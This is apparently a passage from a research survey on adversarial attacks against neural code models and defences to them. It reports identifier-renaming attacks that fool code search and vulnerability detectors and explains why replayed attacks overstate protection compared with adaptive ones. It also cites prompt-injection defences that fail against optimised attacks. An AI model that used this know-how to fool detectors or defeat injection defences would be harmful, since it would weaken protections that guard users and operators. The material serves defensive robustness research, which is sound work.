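Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, also found that adversarial fine-tuning can worsen a vulnerability detector's performance. They fine-tuned a Qwen-3.5 model to separate vulnerable from safe code, then fine-tuned it further on programs altered by semantics-preserving edits that had changed its answer. Over five runs, its average F1 on clean code fell from 0.569 to 0.423 and its recall from 0.514 to 0.407. Recall varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.284, so a single run could produce a much better or much worse model than the average.

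Dankworth and colleagues avoided the loss by choosing the adversarial examples differently. They attached small classifiers to the model's hidden layers to read off five memory-safety concepts, such as whether the code checks the bounds of an array. They then wrote a rule that code is vulnerable if it combines a risky memory operation with, for example, an unchecked allocation. They added an altered program to the training data if the alteration changed whether the model's internal concepts and its answer obeyed this rule. After retraining on these examples, the average F1 on clean code was 0.587, about the same as before. They report only clean scores for code, so it is unknown whether the method makes the detector harder to fool.

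Robustness training seems to reduce performance less in models that write code. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned each of six code language models separately on one clean and 32 altered datasets, producing 198 models. The alterations were typing errors, synonyms and rephrasings in the written instructions, while the programs stayed the same. Training on altered data usually lowered their measure of lost robustness by about 4% to 6%. It also usually lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by 1% to 3%, compared with training on clean data. The test instructions were altered in fixed ways, so the results are evidence about careless users more than about attackers who search for the most harmful wording.

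### Retraining a code search model

*Vulnerable Code Search* tested both fixed and newly made attacks on the same retrained models, so it can show how much the two kinds of test differ. Each model ranks code snippets by how similar their vectors are to the query's vector. The attacker renames identifiers in an irrelevant snippet to raise its similarity, and the study measures success as that gain, on a scale with a maximum of 100.

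The researchers fine-tuned two versions of CodeT5+. They trained the robust-only version on queries paired with their correct snippets, with altered snippets as the wrong matches, and the mixed version on the same data plus ordinary search data. The fixed attacks came from the original CodeT5+ and from OASIS. For the new attack, they computed gradients on the fine-tuned weights and chose new names.

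The table shows results on CosQA, a set of Python search queries. Search quality is measured by mean reciprocal rank, and the next column gives the percentage of queries with the right snippet in the first five results. The last three columns show the similarity the attacker gained, so lower is better for the defender.

| Model | Search quality | Right snippet in top five | Fixed attack, from original CodeT5+ | Fixed attack, from OASIS | New attack on the fine-tuned model |
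|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CodeT5+ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 39.90 | 22.25 | – |
| Robust-only | 34.1 | 42.6 | −22.70 | −15.70 | 7.14 |
| Mixed | 72.3 | 89.4 | 4.00 | 4.42 | 34.70 |

Mixed fine-tuning worked very well against the fixed attacks, removing 90% of the gain from the old CodeT5+ attack without reducing search quality. But the new attack recovered most of that gain, reaching 34.70 on the fine-tuned model, compared with 39.90 for the original attack on the original model. On the original CodeT5+, a correct snippet's similarity was on average 33.55 higher than an irrelevant one's. If fine-tuning left that gap roughly unchanged, a gain of 34.70 is enough to make an average irrelevant snippet score as high as the correct one.

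Robust-only fine-tuning withstood the new attack but halved search quality. Gains under the fixed attacks were negative, meaning that snippets altered to resemble the query now scored lower than the originals. The model seems to have learned to treat names resembling the query as a sign of a wrong match. In ordinary searches such names usually indicate a right match, so the model lost some of its best evidence, which may explain the drop in quality.

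The new attack needs the fine-tuned weights, which a company can keep secret. For an attacker who can work only on some other model, the fixed results are a reasonable estimate, and the mixed version is a clear improvement. But snippets made on the mixed model also worked on other search models, with gains of 15.54 on OASIS, 29.93 on Nomic-embed-code and 22.61 on Voyage-code-3. Publishing a hardened model therefore gives attackers another good source of attacks on other models.

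### Why replayed examples overstate protection

Replaying a saved adversarial example tests whether that one program still works, while an attacker cares whether any program does.

Suppose an attacker can choose among 200 names for a variable, and ten of them fool the model. Retraining changes which names work but not how many, so a new random set of ten fools the retrained model. A name saved from the old attack now has a 5% chance of working. A test that replays saved names would therefore suggest that retraining stops 95% of attacks, yet an attacker who searches all 200 names again succeeds every time. The results for the mixed search model look much like this.

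Replaying saved attacks can also understate how often attacks succeed against a passive defence, even though the model stays the same. Suppose a filter removes nine misleading names out of ten. If the test replays one saved name per program, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who can run the filter can try all ten names that fool the model, and the probability that at least one gets past is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if the filter's decisions on different names are independent.

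Image researchers faced this problem earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says any proposed defence must include an attempt at an adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) accepts tests against attackers who are unaware of the defence only as a sanity check, because "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard".

A new search does not always produce a strong attack. Replaying old examples on a retrained model is a transferred attack, with the model's earlier weights as the source. The detector study compared transferred strings with freshly optimised ones on undefended models. For renaming, optimising strings on the model itself raised the success rate from 4.72% to 85.41% on CodeAstra and from 26.94% to 92.60% on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. But on Llama, transferred strings in comments succeeded 64.50% of the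 time and freshly optimised ones only 42.01%, probably because the search got stuck.

The hardened Llama's 0.16% for comments comes from one new search, and a better search or a transferred string might do more. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and counting the most effective one for each input. If old strings fool a model on 30% of programs and new strings fool it on a different 30%, the attacker's success rate by this count is 60%.

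Cost may explain why replay tests remain common. Mu and colleagues estimated the cost of running ALERT against a system that cleans every input with GPT-4. In clone detection, the attack sends more than 2,000 queries per program, at about 300 tokens each, or roughly $18 per adversarial example at the price of the version they used. Testing 1,000 programs would have cost about $18,000. The same test would be affordable on their own repair model, which has 7 billion parameters and is much cheaper to run. In a deployed service, the owner pays for the cleaning, so an attacker could run up the owner's bill just by searching for adversarial examples.

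Outside code, work on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, shows the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *SecOPD* (2026), a defence called Meta-SecAlign let through 28.9% of fixed attacks but 94.0% of attacks optimised against it. The paper's own method let through 9.0% of the optimised attacks, so a trained defence can pass an adaptive test. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) uses non-adaptive attacks only as a baseline and focuses its tests of Google's Gemini models on attackers who know the defence.

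### Training on a stronger attack

The best recent evidence that adversarial training can hold up against a new search method comes from malware detection. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that classify Android apps by features such as permissions and calls to system functions. These detectors don't read source code, so they aren't neural code models in the sense used here, but the attack is similar because the attacker adds harmless code to a malicious app until the detector accepts it.

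McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on examples from two attacks, then attacked those detectors with full access to them. Training on examples from their own attack, which learns a general strategy for choosing what to add, kept the success of both attacks below 17%. Training on examples from the older attack, APG, left a detector more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. Whether protection carried over to an unseen attack therefore depended on the quality of the attack used in training. This agrees with the earlier results on CodeBERT, where mixed examples protected better than plain renaming.

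The protection shrank when attackers could add pieces of code that the defender had not used in training. Routine updates also weakened it. Malware changes over time, so the owner of a detector has to keep updating it with newly labelled apps. These updates restored the hardened detectors' accuracy but made them easier to fool, and McFadden and colleagues had to build robustness into the updates to keep the detectors both accurate and hard to fool. Code models face the same problem whenever a developer fine-tunes a hardened model on new data, but neither the detector study nor the search study tested how much protection remains after such fine-tuning.
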